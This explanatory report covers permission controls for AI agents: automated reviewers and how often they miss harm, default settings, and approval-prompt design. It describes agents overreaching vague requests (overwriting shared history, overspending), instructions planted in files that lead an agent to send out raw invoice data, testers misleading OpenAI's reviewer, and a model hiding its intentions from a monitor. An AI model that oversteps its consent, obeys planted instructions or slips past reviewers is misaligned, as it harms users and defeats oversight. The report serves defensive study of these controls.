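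Claude Code's reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it clears the action, the action runs. Otherwise, a second stage reasons about the same information at greater length and makes the final decision. This saves computing time because most actions need only the first stage.

In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer's first stage alone missed 6.6% of real overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the additional misses so that developers would face fewer false blocks.

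In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a developer might tell an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The reviewer would identify this as destructive but still treat the request as permission. Similarly, a reviewer might treat "sort out the present" as permission to spend twice the group's agreed budget.

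The 17% comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which the reviewer missed, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 9% to 30%. The sample consists of actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any kinds of harm that tend to go unnoticed.

### What automated reviewers miss

Miss rates vary widely in newer tests, depending mostly on the actions tested. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote requests that made the user's aim clear but left the scope vague, for instance by not specifying how much the agent should touch. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack its automated reviewer, strengthened the reviewer, and let Apollo test it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

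| Reviewer | Harmful actions in the test | Missed | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, early 2026 | 52 real overreaching actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, tested by Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Overreach on deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% | 31.9% of those the reviewer judged |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | One planted command for each of 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
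| Claude Code, after Apollo's tests | Synthetic attacks | 7%, down from 12% | Not reported |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Synthetic overreach | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

Cursor has not published how often its automated reviewer allows actions it should block. Gomes and McPeak report that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it judges, a figure that includes both correct and mistaken blocks. They tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from the company's own work and on invented cases of rarer dangers.

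The 81% is alarming, though Ji and colleagues attribute the gap with Anthropic's 17% to fundamentally different tasks. Part of the problem was that the reviewer never saw over a third of the actions that changed something, because they were edits to files inside the project. The agent often used such edits to do what it would otherwise have done with a command. But the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did judge. So a reviewer can do well on clear cases and still be poor at working out what a vague request permits.

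Harm hidden inside a script is hard for automated reviewers to detect too. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears a project's old build files and rebuilds it. If somebody has changed the project's instructions, the same command can delete the source code. A reviewer that sees only the command can't tell whether the instructions have been changed.

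Wu and colleagues tested several reviewers on 102 tasks in which a tool with a harmless name would destroy a file. Each task also had a safe version, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The dangerous tasks ended in harm 71.6% of the time without a reviewer and 62.7% of the time with Claude Code's reviewer.

Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, records what it does and passes the record to a reviewing model. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the workspace to its earlier state. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked only 1% of the safe twins. Without the record, the same reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the twins, so it had been catching dangers largely by blocking tasks indiscriminately.

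Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and most of the test on which it did best, and they didn't include attackers who try to fool it. Caper also has to cut off the network while it tries out a command, because otherwise an email or a payment would go out before the reviewer had seen its effect. It would therefore be of little use for the leaving present.

Deliberate attacks are harder to measure. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against its newest models with the reviewer on. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that the reviewer is better than constant approval prompts but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He doubts that any reviewer could stop an attack in which instructions in a project's own documentation lead the agent to install a package that steals data. Trębacz and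 colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving some commands. They also warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent.

A reviewer that refers doubtful actions to the user instead of blocking them stops a bad action only if she rejects it. Yan gave a second group of participants a model that let some actions through and referred the rest. The model referred all seven overreaching actions, but the participants approved 46% of them.

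### An illustration with 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The illustration below uses error rates from different studies, so its numbers are much too rough to serve as a forecast.

The careful user performs like Yan's participants, catching 60% of harmful actions, wrongly refusing 5.9% of ordinary ones, and taking about 8 seconds over each. The tired user catches 5% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts. Nobody measured the tired testers' false blocks or speed, so this comparison assumes that she refuses 1% of ordinary actions and spends 2 seconds on each prompt. The automated reviewer has Anthropic's original error rates, and the user spends a minute sorting out each block.

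| | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | Ordinary actions blocked, of 9,990 | User's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 6 | 589 | 22 hours |
| Tired user | 0.5 | 100 | 5.6 hours |
| Automated reviewer | 8.3 (between 7.0 and 9.1) | 40 | 48 minutes |

The tired user does worst of the three. She spends most of a working day on prompts and catches, on average, one harmful action in every two batches of this size. Switching her to auto-approve with no reviewer would remove very little protection, which is consistent with both Anthropic's argument and Green's.

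The automated reviewer does better than the careful user here, but that depends on how careful she is. Anthropic says that someone who reviews every action carefully may do better than its own reviewer. If the user caught nine of the ten harmful actions and spent 30 seconds on every action she reviewed, she would prevent slightly more harm than the automated reviewer, but it would take her 83 hours. Hardly anyone would keep that up, and harmful actions would be harder to catch because they are rare.

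The range in the table shows only the uncertainty from testing 52 actions. The number of harmful actions the reviewer catches out of ten would also vary by chance. At a miss rate of 17%, it would catch all ten only about 16% of the time. That would rise to 39% if the true miss rate were 9%, and fall to 3% if it were 30%.

The kind of harm matters more than either. If all ten actions resembled the ambiguous cases that Ji and colleagues tested, the reviewer would catch about two and would also block many more ordinary actions. Every harm also counts equally in the table, although a deleted database can do more damage than all 589 of the careful user's false blocks combined.

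A careful user could also check everything the automated reviewer had allowed. If she still caught 60% of the harmful actions, she would stop an average of one more per batch, but the checking would take her nearly 22 hours. She and the reviewer may miss the same things, though, as they do when a script hides what a command will do. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of the commands that the reviewer had allowed, and at that rate she would stop one more harmful action in every eleven batches. Checking only the hundred actions that would be hardest to undo would take her about 13 minutes.

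## How far default settings decide what users delegate

An agent's permission setting determines whether a tired user, an automated reviewer or nobody checks its actions. A user who never opens the settings gets the maker's default, and hands over that much authority without deciding to. This is an example of the default effect, people's tendency to end up with the option that applies if they do nothing. Studies of pensions, organ donation and web search give some idea of how many users will keep the default a company picks.

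### Why people leave a setting alone

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) considers three reasons people might keep a default. Keeping it takes no effort, while changing it means finding the setting and thinking about it. People may also read the default as a recommendation from whoever chose it. Or they may treat it as something they already have, so that giving it up feels like a loss.

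These explanations lead to different predictions about an agent's permission settings. Suppose the woman with the inbox sets up a new agent that asks before it sends anything. If only effort keeps her from changing that setting, she will change it as soon as that is easier than keeping it, for instance when an approval card includes a button that stops the questions.

If a user takes the default as advice, she will keep it for as long as she trusts the maker's judgement. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. When users treat the default as advice, a warning on the looser setting will also do more to keep them on the default than hiding that setting in a menu. Claude Code puts such a warning in the name of its option for turning off all prompts, "dangerously-skip-permissions".

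When an agent asks for approval by default, turning off the prompts will seem like giving up something valuable if the user feels that she already has their protection. If the same agent auto-approved actions by default, she would have the convenience first, and adding prompts would feel like losing it.

### Pensions and organ donors

Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American employer that began enrolling new staff in its retirement savings plan automatically. New staff could still opt out, and earlier recruits could have opted in. Jachimowicz and colleagues report that employees were 50% more likely to take part when enrolment was the default.

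The most famous example is a 2003 study of organ donation, in which Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine they had just moved to a new state. Some read that residents were not donors unless they signed up, and 42% of them agreed to donate. Others read that residents were donors unless they objected, and 82% of them stayed donors. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% chose to donate. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can hardly explain the gap.

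Johnson and Goldstein compared European countries. In those where people had to sign up, between 4% and 28% were registered as willing to donate their organs, compared with 86% to nearly 100% in those where the law presumed consent. The Netherlands had sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but its rate did not change.

Actual donations differed far less. After adjusting for factors such as education, religion and hospital infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under presumed consent and 14.1 without it. Consent does not always lead to donation, because families can object and hospitals have to be able to use the organs. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), also treats presumed consent as one factor among many.

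An agent's settings could likewise differ from what its user wants, just as presumed consent registers many people as organ donors who never considered the question. An agent that ships with auto-approve on has formal permission from every user, including those who never knew they had a choice.

### How big the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. Where people answered yes or no, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

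Results varied widely around the average. The default clearly worked in 46 of the 58 cases, made no clear difference in ten, and backfired in two. Only about 2% of the variation was due to chance, and the rest came from real differences between the studies.

To find out what those differences were, the researchers had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design involved each of the three explanations. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like recommendations or like the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but this is only weak evidence against the effort explanation because the coders had to guess what participants experienced. Defaults also had larger effects on decisions about buying products or services, which is probably the closest category to choosing an agent's settings.

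White and colleagues (2021) found in *The Limits of Defaults* that the advantage of a default fades when people take longer to decide. A user who rushes through an agent's setup screens should therefore be more likely to keep its default settings than one who stops to think about them.

#### The dispute over publication bias

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. According to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, the largest attempt to measure the effect of nudges in general, by Mertens and colleagues, drew on more than 200 studies and 440 effect sizes. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations.

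Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which pushes such averages up. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed Mertens and colleagues' data and concluded that no evidence for nudging remained after correcting for this bias. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also disagreed with Mertens and colleagues' interpretation. Szaszi's co-authors included Goldstein, who had helped make defaults famous with the organ donation study.

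This is a serious problem for anyone who cites the 0.43, but less of one for defaults, because a pooled estimate near zero can include some kinds of nudge that work and many that don't. When Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies of defaults, they found signs that studies with large effects were missing, and adjusting for them raised the estimate to 0.80. They warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. A separate analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, estimated the effect of defaults at 0.58, but from only 14 results and with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00.

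So defaults very probably work, but nobody can tell from these averages how well one will work in a new product. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review that covers the dispute, reports that how susceptible people are to a nudge depends on whether it favours an option they already wanted. Most people want fewer interruptions, so they should be more likely to keep an auto-approve default than an ask-first one.

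#### What is left after a few years

Later pension research suggests that early studies overstated how much defaults raise saving. In *Smaller than We Thought*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in saving, or both. The changes applied only to new staff, so the researchers could compare 62,430 people hired in the year after them with 55,937 hired in the year before. They estimated an average gain in saving of 0.6% of income, whereas methods like those of the early studies would have put it at 2.6%.

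Part of the gain vanished because employees changed jobs and withdrew their savings. Much of the difference also closed because people who hadn't been automatically enrolled signed up or raised their contributions themselves. Many employees also turned down the automatic contribution increases. Earlier work had suggested that about 85% would accept them, but in a larger group of 21 firms only 43% did so on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third.

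A company that compared two defaults for its agent after a week could overestimate their lasting effect, as the early pension studies did. Some users who started on the stricter setting would loosen it in the following months, and the gap between the two groups would shrink. Users who switched to a different agent would also start again on that agent's default, much as employees who changed jobs went back to the lowest saving rate.

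### Paying people to change their search engine

The closest digital comparison is a field experiment on Google and Bing, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited American computer users in spring 2024 and recorded their searches through a browser extension. The final analysis covers 1,461 people, 96% of whom had mostly used Google.

Researchers required some Google users to choose a default search engine and guided them through the settings. Only 1.2% chose Bing. The researchers offered other users $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and nobody reminded them to change back afterwards. Those who accepted the money and switched still made 66% of their searches on Bing after a week, and 46% after two months.

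When the researchers asked some of the people who had stayed with Bing why they did, 42% said that they had forgotten to switch back or that switching was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

Another group helps separate the two explanations. These people were paid to use Bing for two weeks and then had to choose again, so forgetting could not keep them there. Of those who had switched, 33% chose Bing, compared with 1.2% of people who chose without a trial, so using Bing did change people's preferences. If about a third of people like Bing after trying it, and 46% of searches stay there when users aren't asked to choose again, about 13 of those 46 points would be due to inertia. The survey answers suggest a larger share. Neither figure is exact, since the groups used Bing for different lengths of time and different people may have accepted the two offers.

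Allcott and colleagues also built a model of who leaves a default. In simplified form:

share who leave = (1 − φ) × w

Here φ is the share of people who never pay attention to the setting, and w is the share of the others who want the alternative enough to switch. The researchers estimated φ at 34% and found that switching took negligible effort. If people's preferences are the same whichever option is the default, everyone who pays attention gets the option they want, and the default determines the outcome for the other 34%. That is not far from the 27 percentage points in the meta-analysis.

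But preferences did change, so defaults also influence what people want. People who stay on a default don't find out what the alternative is like. If auto-approve is the default, users will quickly learn how pleasant it is to work without prompts, and some who would have asked for prompts will no longer want them.

Someone who tries Bing sees good and bad results every day, but someone who tries auto-approve will learn about its risk much more slowly. If an agent takes one harmful action in a thousand, a user who auto-approves 200 actions has about an 82% chance of seeing no harm. Her new preference for auto-approve would be sincere, but she would have good evidence about its convenience and hardly any about its danger.

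The experiment also suggests that a default's power is not reason enough to change it. In the model, making Bing the default on every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points but leave each consumer $73 a year worse off, because many would be stuck with a search engine they liked less. A better policy was to start people on Bing and ask them to choose later. An agent could similarly start on a strict setting and ask the user to choose after a few weeks, when she knows what sort of prompts she gets.

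The participants were paid survey-takers, younger and better educated than Americans in general. Many also cared little about the choice, since an offer of $1 was enough to bring Bing's share to 31% for two weeks. People may feel more strongly about which AI agent can send their email.

### What agents start with

Michael and Roesner, who compared commercial agents in the early summer of 2026, also reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. Twelve try to spare users the work. Six let people write rules in ordinary language, and five others have no user settings and default to whatever permissions the system infers from the user's request or the situation.

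Twelve proposals enforce their rules predictably, without relying on a model's judgement at decision time, and eleven state the rules in a formal language. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which matters a lot if people mostly accept the default at first. No proposal fully does all three.

Commercial agents generally do let users change their minds, but they start in different places:

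| Agent | Setting for a new user | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before running commands or changing files | Early 2026 |
| Claude Code | Automated reviewer | August 2026 |
| Cursor | Automated reviewer, for many users | 2026 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Asks; an automated reviewer is available but off | June 2026 |
| Claude chatbot | Asks, though a model clears some actions itself | June 2026 |
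| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | Asks before every action that needs permission | June 2026 |

The biggest recent change is Claude Code's move from asking the user for approval to having a model decide. ChatGPT has also loosened its approval process, but only for users who turn on the new "Always allow" or automatic approval options. In June, Michael and Roesner found no way to approve ChatGPT's actions in advance.

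A setting's name can be misleading. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. Once a user had let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, delete files in a folder, she could not revoke that permission within the app, and any old session she reopened would still have it.

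An automated reviewer also has default settings. Anthropic ships Claude Code's reviewer with more than twenty rules about what to block, and the reviewer initially treats only the developer's current project as trusted. Developers can change the rules, and Anthropic recommends editing the supplied list rather than writing a new one. Developers who keep the list unchanged let Anthropic decide what counts as dangerous. That may be sensible, since Anthropic has seen far more accidents than any one developer.

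### Why ask-first doesn't hold

Claude Code's old default looks like a counterexample to this pattern. It required users to approve actions first, yet they often ran it on full auto-approve, and the most experienced users did so about twice as often as new ones. Users moved away from the default as they gained experience, though one might have expected them to get used to it.

The usual account of defaults assumes that keeping one is free. An employee who stays in a pension plan fills in no forms. An ask-first default, by contrast, takes a little effort at every step, and someone who wants to avoid effort will turn it off. She has reason to do so when

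n × c > s + r

n is the number of prompts she still expects, c is the time each one takes, s is the time it takes to change the setting, and r is the time she expects to lose to extra mistakes after changing it. With 60 prompts a day at five seconds each, she spends five minutes a day on them. If changing the setting takes one minute and she thinks the extra risk is small, she can expect to save time overall on the first day. Someone who sees two prompts a week may never change it.

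The prompts also keep reminding her that she can change the setting. In the search experiment, about a third of people never paid attention to their default, but a default that interrupts people is hard to ignore. Choi and colleagues suggest something similar for pensions. Employees in their sample rejected automatic increases more often than those in another large set of plans, possibly because the dates of the increases were more noticeable.

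Each approval prompt that proves harmless also makes the default less convincing as advice. A developer who has approved a hundred requests without incident may conclude that the maker was overcautious. Even if that is true for ordinary commands, the caution could still be warranted for a rare one that deletes a database.

A strict default can leave users with less protection than a moderate one would if the easiest way to avoid its prompts is to turn protection off. Anthropic says that before Claude Code had an automated reviewer, users had two ways to escape approval fatigue. They could use a sandbox, which was safe but had to be configured for each new capability, or they could skip permissions altogether, which required no upkeep but gave no protection. A developer who only wanted fewer prompts therefore had a good reason to choose the most dangerous setting.

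Standing permissions are a less obvious way to bypass the ask-first default. Many users who nominally kept that default and approved actions by hand had also written very broad rules for convenience, such as one that allows any shell command. Anthropic now suspends the broadest of these rules when a user switches to the automated reviewer, because the commands that could do the most damage would otherwise never reach the reviewer.

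Michael and Roesner also found few middle options elsewhere. Codex's automated reviewer, for example, covers either every tool in a session or none, so a user can't have it review routine file edits while she approves the emails herself.

This explanation fits what is known, but the evidence is indirect because heavy users may have disliked prompts from the start. A company could test it by randomly assigning new users different defaults and following them for several months, as Allcott and colleagues did with search.

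### A million users under four defaults

Suppose a million people start using an agent. The example below applies the model from the search experiment, with the following assumptions:

- If the default doesn't interrupt people, 34% never think about changing it, as in the search experiment. If it asks first, only 10% never do.
- Of those who do think about it, 40% want prompts, 45% want an automated reviewer, and 15% want the agent to act with no check at all.
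- If the product has no automated reviewer, the 45% who would have chosen one choose auto-approve.

The first figure comes from Allcott and colleagues' estimate for search engines, and the rest are invented. With an ask-first default, 900,000 people think about the setting and 60% of them switch away from it, so 540,000 run their agents without routine prompts.

| Default | Prompts | Automated reviewer | No check | Total without routine prompts |
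|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first, no reviewer available | 460,000 | 0 | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Ask first, reviewer available | 460,000 | 405,000 | 135,000 | 540,000 |
| Automated reviewer | 264,000 | 637,000 | 99,000 | 736,000 |
| Auto-approve, reviewer available | 264,000 | 297,000 | 439,000 | 736,000 |

Changing the default from ask-first to either of the looser settings means another 196,000 people no longer get prompts. But the number of people with no check depends at least as much on what else the product offers. Adding an automated reviewer while keeping the ask-first default cuts that number from 540,000 to 135,000. The ask-first default without a reviewer leaves more people with no check than the auto-approve default with one.

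That last result depends on the third assumption. If half of the people who wanted a reviewer accepted prompts when they couldn't have one, about 338,000 would be unchecked under the strict default, fewer than the 439,000 under auto-approve. The example also leaves out how trying a setting changes what people want. If a third of those who switch back to prompts under the reviewer default came to prefer the reviewer, the number with prompts would fall from 264,000 to 176,000.

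The 460,000 people who keep their prompts under an ask-first default may also be at risk, because prompts protect only people who still read them.

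## Whether approval prompts can be designed to hold attention

Prompts can lose a user's attention quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repetitions.

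Researchers have been testing ways to make security warnings harder to ignore since long before there were AI agents. Like approval prompts, these warnings interrupt people who want to get on with something else. But a warning is usually meant to discourage people from continuing, whereas people see an approval prompt when the agent needs to do something for a job they gave it.

### How attention fades over days and weeks

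Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day the participants saw 40 different warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. On the first day, their eyes paused at an average of 9.1 points during each three-second viewing. By the fifth day, the average had fallen to 7.4.

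Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, concludes that people tune out warnings automatically rather than through carelessness. If so, telling users to concentrate won't help much.

Half of the warnings kept changing their appearance, for example by adding a symbol, turning red, jiggling or growing larger. Attention to these warnings faded more slowly than attention to the rest, and the advantage lasted all week.

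However, people who look at a warning less may still obey it, since they might recognise it at a glance and know what to do. To test this, Vance and colleagues ran a field experiment in which 102 students used their own phones for three weeks. Every weekday, the students downloaded and ranked three little-known apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and had quizzed them to make sure they knew the list.

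The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, but they still became less cautious. At the start, they rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%.

Vance and colleagues fitted a model to these decisions. Leaving out the effect of days off, it says that for warnings with a fixed appearance

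ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2.08 − 0.027n

Here p is the chance that a typical student rejects a risky app, and n is the number of warnings the student has already seen. The formula gives 89% at the start and 54% after 71 warnings, about the number a student saw in three weeks. For warnings whose appearance changed, 0.027 becomes 0.012, so the decline slowed by a little more than half.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups, yet the students with changing warnings stayed much more cautious. This is good evidence that a warning's appearance matters, but some of the decline in caution in both groups could be a reasonable response to weeks without harm.

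The students also had an easier job than someone overseeing an agent, since they only had to spot one of four permissions. A red approval card might make a user look longer without helping her judge whether a reply should go to the person it's addressed to.

### What browser makers learned

People don't ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* reports how Chrome and Firefox users responded to about 25 million real warnings in May and June 2013. The warnings were for malware (harmful software), phishing sites (which trick people into giving away passwords), and SSL errors (which occur when the browser can't confirm a site's identity). This table shows how often users clicked through to the site anyway.

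| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Akhawe and Felt took the low figures as proof that warnings can work, and the large gap between the two SSL warnings as a sign that design matters. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and called the connection "untrusted". But appearance probably explains only part of the gap. Chrome didn't let users click through on some important sites, such as PayPal, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered which sites a user had accepted, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who refused one site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behavior.

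Akhawe and Felt doubt that extra clicks explain why users clicked through Firefox's SSL warning, which took three clicks, less often than Chrome's, which took one. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks and Firefox's took one, but Chrome users clicked through more often. About 85% of people who reached the last step of Firefox's SSL warning went ahead. Users seem to decide once whether to continue and then click as many times as they have to. A second prompt asking "Are you sure?" after the user presses "Allow" would probably achieve very little.

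False alarms may matter more. Users obeyed the malware and phishing warnings most, and nearly all of those were correct, whereas many SSL warnings appeared because someone had misconfigured a harmless site. This is a problem for approval prompts, because nearly everything an agent asks to do is fine.

Google then redesigned Chrome's SSL warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues failed to make the new version easy to understand, but nearly 30% more users chose the safe option. So a design can steer people to safety even when it fails to explain the danger. An agent's maker can't easily copy this approach, because while a browser can push everyone towards leaving a suspicious site, an approval card that pushed everyone towards refusing would stop the agent from doing its job.

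Google's newest warning relies on rarity to hold users' attention. It covers websites that still use HTTP, an older kind of connection that lets an attacker read or alter what passes between the user and the site. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) explains that warning about every such connection would have interrupted about one page visit in 50. Chrome therefore doesn't warn people again about sites they visit regularly. It also doesn't warn about private sites, such as those on an office network, because they are harder to attack. Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic, expecting that they could switch to secure connections before the warning reached everyone.

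In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Google has now turned the warning on for all users, as *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced in October. The released version still doesn't repeat the warning for sites the user has approved, according to *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026).

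Thompson and colleagues counted the warnings people saw, not the ones they obeyed, so their trial doesn't establish that people read rare warnings. An agent's maker should be careful about copying the rule against repeating warnings, because an insecure website poses much the same risk on every visit, while an agent could send a colleague a lunch invitation on Monday and a confidential contract on Tuesday.

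### Showing what an action would do

An approval prompt can hold a user's attention and still leave out what she needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so even a careful user might approve the request.

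Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or refuse an agent's requests, with 20 people using each of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

The first interface was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as which file the agent would send. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but a short statement just above the buttons connected the ones that mattered. In the invoice example, the user read there that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. She had to judge for herself whether this broke her instructions, and she could open the log entries behind the statement.

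| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. The conventional prompt showed neither the user's instructions nor where the file had come from, so many of the 55% were probably short of information rather than careless.

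The benefit of connecting the facts is less certain. People with the consequence statement approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, compared with 39 of 120 for people with the log. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. Their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the statement may have made no difference to safety. The evidence that it saved time, about five seconds per decision, is a little stronger.

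The new interface did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a diagram might work better.

Participants also refused more legitimate requests as the interfaces got more informative. These extra refusals would matter a great deal in ordinary use, where harmful requests are rare. If ten of 10,000 actions were harmful, then at the experiment's rates, replacing the conventional prompt with the consequence statement would stop about three more harmful actions, but users would wrongly refuse about 580 more ordinary ones. Real users would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds, since harmful requests were so common in the experiment. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become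 the main danger when violations are rare, but their 20-minute sessions couldn't test this.

The statement's accuracy also depends on the software that writes it. The statements in the user study were always correct, but Hossain and colleagues tested the monitoring software separately. This software tracks what the agent does and which files it uses to create others. It detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 75% when attacks were adapted to evade it and 64% when part of the record was missing. A user who has learned to rely on the statement may be less likely to notice a violation that it omits.

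Software that can detect a violation well enough to describe it can often just block the action. When the monitor blocked everything it flagged or couldn't assess, one agent's unauthorised actions fell from 52 in 120 attacks to 6, and another's fell from 58 to 7, with no person involved. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest letting the software handle the clear cases and asking the user when evidence is missing. The user would see fewer prompts, each with a reason to think about it.

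### Making users think first

Friction is effort that a designer adds before an action to make the user think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms of it in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment in which 199 people made decisions with help from an AI. Some had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for the advice to appear, and some saw it only if they asked. Overall, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than designs that simply displayed the advice with an explanation.

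But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also did more for people who enjoy effortful thinking than for people who don't, so they may do least for the users who most need help.

People taking advice can often decide for themselves first. The woman can't decide whether to approve an action before she knows what it is, but she could do something similar by saying beforehand what she expects. Before the agent buys the leaving present, she could enter the item, the most she will pay and the people who should get the email. The card would then highlight anything that didn't match. This could work well for a present but badly for shell commands, because a developer often can't predict which commands a job will need.

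Forcing people to wait before they can dismiss a warning might not make them think about it, even though people who ignore warnings tend to do so quickly. In Akhawe and Felt's data, 47% of the decisions to click through Chrome's SSL warning took less than 1.5 seconds, while 47% of the decisions to leave took less than 3.5 seconds. The people who left may have taken longer because they were already thinking about the warning. If the others had to wait two more seconds, they might just spend the time on something else, such as glancing at their phones.

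A prompt can also include a question when the stakes are high. Mitchell and colleagues suggest "What assumption does this approval rest on?" The woman might answer that the group agreed on the blue scarf, realise that she isn't sure, and check the email thread. By the tenth such question, though, she might be typing "looks fine" every time.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, proposes "dynamic cognitive friction", in which an agent would recognise when a request breaks no rule but is too ambiguous to carry out without checking. An agent told to "clean up old branches", for example, would ask whether the user meant the copies on the shared server. The user would then have to make a choice and couldn't just press "Allow". But the agent has to notice the ambiguity, and automated reviewers have done badly on vague requests.

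Whichever form friction takes, people's dislike of it is a practical problem because they can turn prompts off or switch to a less demanding agent. A company that chose between designs by asking users which they preferred could easily discard the one that protected them best.

### Changing what the user reviews

Mitchell and colleagues propose having users decide first, adding delays and questions, and changing what users are asked to look at.

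One of these remedies is to group related actions, so that the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows it as a single diff. For the leaving present, the woman would see the order, the text of the email, the recipients and each person's share on one page, instead of approving them on separate cards. She might then notice that the colleague who is leaving is among the recipients, which is easy to miss when the names appear alone. The agent would have to prepare the order and the email without sending either, so grouping doesn't suit jobs in which each step depends on a real response to the one before.

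The evidence for grouping actions is indirect. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single requests, but the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most hidden defects in finished code at first. A fairer test would give people the same actions either one at a time or as a batch and compare how many harmful ones they caught.

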